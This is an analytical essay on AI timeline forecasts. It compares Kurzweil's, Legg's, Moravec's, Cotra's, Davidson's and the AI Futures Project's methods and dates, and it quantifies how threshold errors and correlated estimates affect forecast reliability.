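Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is based on a much higher threshold. He estimated the combined computing power of all living people at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world to manufacture that much new computing power every year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the singularity should require the larger figure.

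Replacing "a billion times" with "a million times" makes the date only about four years earlier, because Kurzweil expected computing to improve ever faster. His figures imply that price-performance would grow about fivefold a year between the early 2030s and mid-2040s.

The actual trend has been much slower. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which is growth of roughly 68% a year. If that rate continued, price-performance would take 40 years to improve a billionfold, and the hardware he had predicted for 2045 would arrive in the 2070s. Kurzweil has still kept his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045.

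Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also compared computers with the brain, and around 2000 he expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* reports that in 2009 he put the most likely year at about 2025 and the average of his probability distribution at about 2028. The average is later because he gave some probability to much later dates.

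Legg repeated the 2028 date in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave a 50% chance that AI able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do will exist by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that. If his original forecast was about full AGI, it has slipped by several years, even though he still gives 2028 as a date.

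### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy changed the question from how fast a machine must run to how much computing it takes to train one. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several guesses, called anchors, at the training compute required and took a weighted average (Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*).

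Some anchors were based on the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks an AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The largest anchor was the total computation in the brains of all animals during evolution, which Alexander gives as 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations.

Cotra's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of growth in effective compute, which was about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. He places her threshold about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, above GPT-3. Starting from 2020, effective compute would reach that threshold in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Both dates would be later if growth in spending slowed along the way.

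About three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they became 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Her main source had found a rate of about 1.7 for image recognition, but she lowered it because researchers can improve results on a narrow benchmark more easily than they can improve general ability. Alexander argues that the benchmark instead understated progress, because most of the gains on that easy task had already been made, while harder tasks had more room for improvement.

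In 2023 Davidson published a related model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, and its median date was 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model and got 2030. That date depends on the 3.0 figure for algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that algorithms improve that quickly without growth in computing.

Critics have focused on the anchors. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that averaging helps only if the process producing the estimates is sound. It gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes serious and equal chances of the Second Coming and of help from aliens. Nobody would trust the rest of the forecast, even if the two cancel out.

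Alexander's point shows that the date did not depend on the strangest anchors. It is not evidence that the middle anchor is right, and correcting the growth rate does not test that anchor either.

### Dates for different events

The table compares these forecasts with ones based on output, revenue and counts of events.

| Forecast | Proxy | Target | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Price-performance | $1,000 buys the brain's estimated computing power | 2020s | Hardware keeps improving at the pace of the 1990s |
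| Kurzweil, 2005 | Price-performance | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Brain research supplies the software |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Price-performance | Yearly production of computing reaches a billion times all human brainpower | 2045 | Hardware improves ever faster |
| Legg, 2009 | Computing power | Human-level AI | 2028 (average) | Computing keeps growing |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's milestones | Milestones become infinitely frequent | 2029 | The hyperbola holds, which he does not expect |
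| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute | Transformative AI | About 2050 (median) | Her growth rates and anchors are right |
| Roodman, 2020 | GWP | Output becomes infinite | 2047 (median) | The curve since 10,000 BCE still applies |
| Davidson, 2021 | Years, researchers and training compute | AI does virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost | 8% chance by 2036 | Current abilities are ignored |
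| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Revenue | Leading AI companies earn $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 | Revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold a year |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Coding speed-up | Automated Coder | About May 2028 | Kokotajlo's inputs, with no deliberate slowdown |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different events. An AI that can replace programmers could arrive in 2028 even if output doesn't explode until 2047, so those two forecasts do not conflict. Moravec also gave an earlier date for cheap hardware than for human-level robots. In 1999 he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

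Other forecasts disagree. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for passing a Turing test is hard to reconcile with an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, even though passing the test is probably easier than doing every cognitive task. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that even Open Philanthropy's own reports differed, with Cotra's anchors giving a median about 30 years away, Davidson's event-based method a significantly later one, and his compute-based model a significantly earlier one.

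### How much a wrong threshold matters

If the threshold is wrong by some factor, the forecast date shifts by the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a tenfold error in a series that grows 30% a year, the shift is log 10 ÷ log 1.3, or 8.8 years.

| Proxy | Yearly growth | Shift from a twofold error | Shift from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3% | 23 years | 78 years |
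| Price-performance of computing | 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Training compute or revenue | Fourfold | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| Training compute or revenue | Fivefold | 5 months | 1.4 years |

Output looks by far the worst proxy here because the comparison assumes that thresholds are uncertain by a factor of ten. Forecasters are seldom that unsure of an output threshold, since they usually define it relative to today's economy. A forecaster who expects to reach a target when world output is between two and three times its present level has a range of 14 years.

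Estimates of the brain's computing power vary much more. Moravec's lowest figure and Kurzweil's differ by a factor of 10,000, or 35 years of progress at 30% a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold error in the amount needed for human-level AI would shift the date by only five years. But that growth depends on rising budgets. If spending levelled off and training compute grew by only 30% a year, the same error would shift the date by 26 years.

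### Three methods from one group

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared three proxies, all with the Automated Coder as the target. One was revenue, through the fit to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another was the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR measures time horizons for coding tasks, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

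The group's preferred proxy was the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes programmers at leading AI companies faster. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group's simple version assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. This gives

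months left = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 21

or about May 2028. The threshold matters little, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months.

Today's speed-up matters more, and it is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a survey, which Kokotajlo's group suspects is too high. With the other inputs unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to about April 2030, and a speed-up of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

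With Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's full model gave nearly the same date by all three methods. He had chosen the inputs without calculating their results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He also compared real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in 2025. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

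The group warns that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results before choosing their inputs. The one exception was Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, who saw the output of the simple speed-up model before he set his own inputs for that method.

### What agreement is worth

The three methods are far from independent. Each estimates how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, and the same model converts that amount into a date. If the model's growth rate for effective compute is too high, all three dates will be too early. Revenue also pays for computing, so a fall in revenue growth would slow the growth of training compute and therefore improvements in time horizons and coding speed-up.

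Changes to the shared model can move the date more than the choice of proxy. When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of modelling changes rather than new evidence. Kokotajlo's date was then 2029 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and 2034 if they grew exponentially. The close agreement in 2026 therefore depends partly on which curve he chose for one of the methods.

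Statistics can show how much such overlap reduces the value of agreement. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

error of the average = error of one estimate × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n]

Averaging three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the typical error by 0.93, a reduction of only about 7%. The table also gives the typical gap between two estimates that are each typically wrong by three years.

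| Correlation between errors | Error reduction from averaging three | Typical gap between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 18% | 3.0 years |
| 0.8 | 7% | 1.9 years |
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.9 years |

Highly correlated estimates tend to agree even when all of them are wrong. Nobody has measured the correlation between the three methods, so 0.8 is an illustration, but the methods have enough in common that the correlation could easily be that high.

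A less accurate method can improve a forecast more than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of those in the existing estimate. Suppose a forecaster has one estimate with a typical error of three years. Averaging it with two others of the same quality, when the errors of all three have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, reduces the typical error to 2.8 years. Adding only one independent estimate with a typical error of six years, and giving it a fifth of the weight, reduces it to 2.7. Methods based on world output or counts of past events are more likely to have independent errors than another AI trend, but they usually date a different event from the one being forecast, so the forecaster has to guess the time between the two events.

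### Have the brain-based forecasts aged well?

The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, especially those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, compared with what other people probably expected at the time. Moravec was right to emphasise computing. He recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were powerful enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, but progress since then has needed vastly more computing.

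The dates have a weaker record. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 look plausible but are still in the future. Moravec's dates from the 1970s passed without human-level machines, although he had made them conditional on very large projects that nobody funded. His 1988 forecast is hard to score. The AI Futures Project lists it as AGI in 2010, but the passage usually quoted from his book *Mind Children* gives 2010 only as the date when a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power, and 2030 as the date for a $1,000 computer. Forecasters whose dates now look reasonable are also more likely to be remembered than those who used the same method and got it wrong.

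Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2023 was too optimistic. The price-performance chart in his 2024 book ends at a trillion calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 bought at most 10^15 calculations per second in 2023, a tenth of what he had expected. At 68% growth a year, the hardware is at least four years behind his forecast. If a computer does reach his target by 2029, it will probably be because companies spent billions of dollars on training, whereas his forecast assumed that the brain's computing power would cost $1,000.
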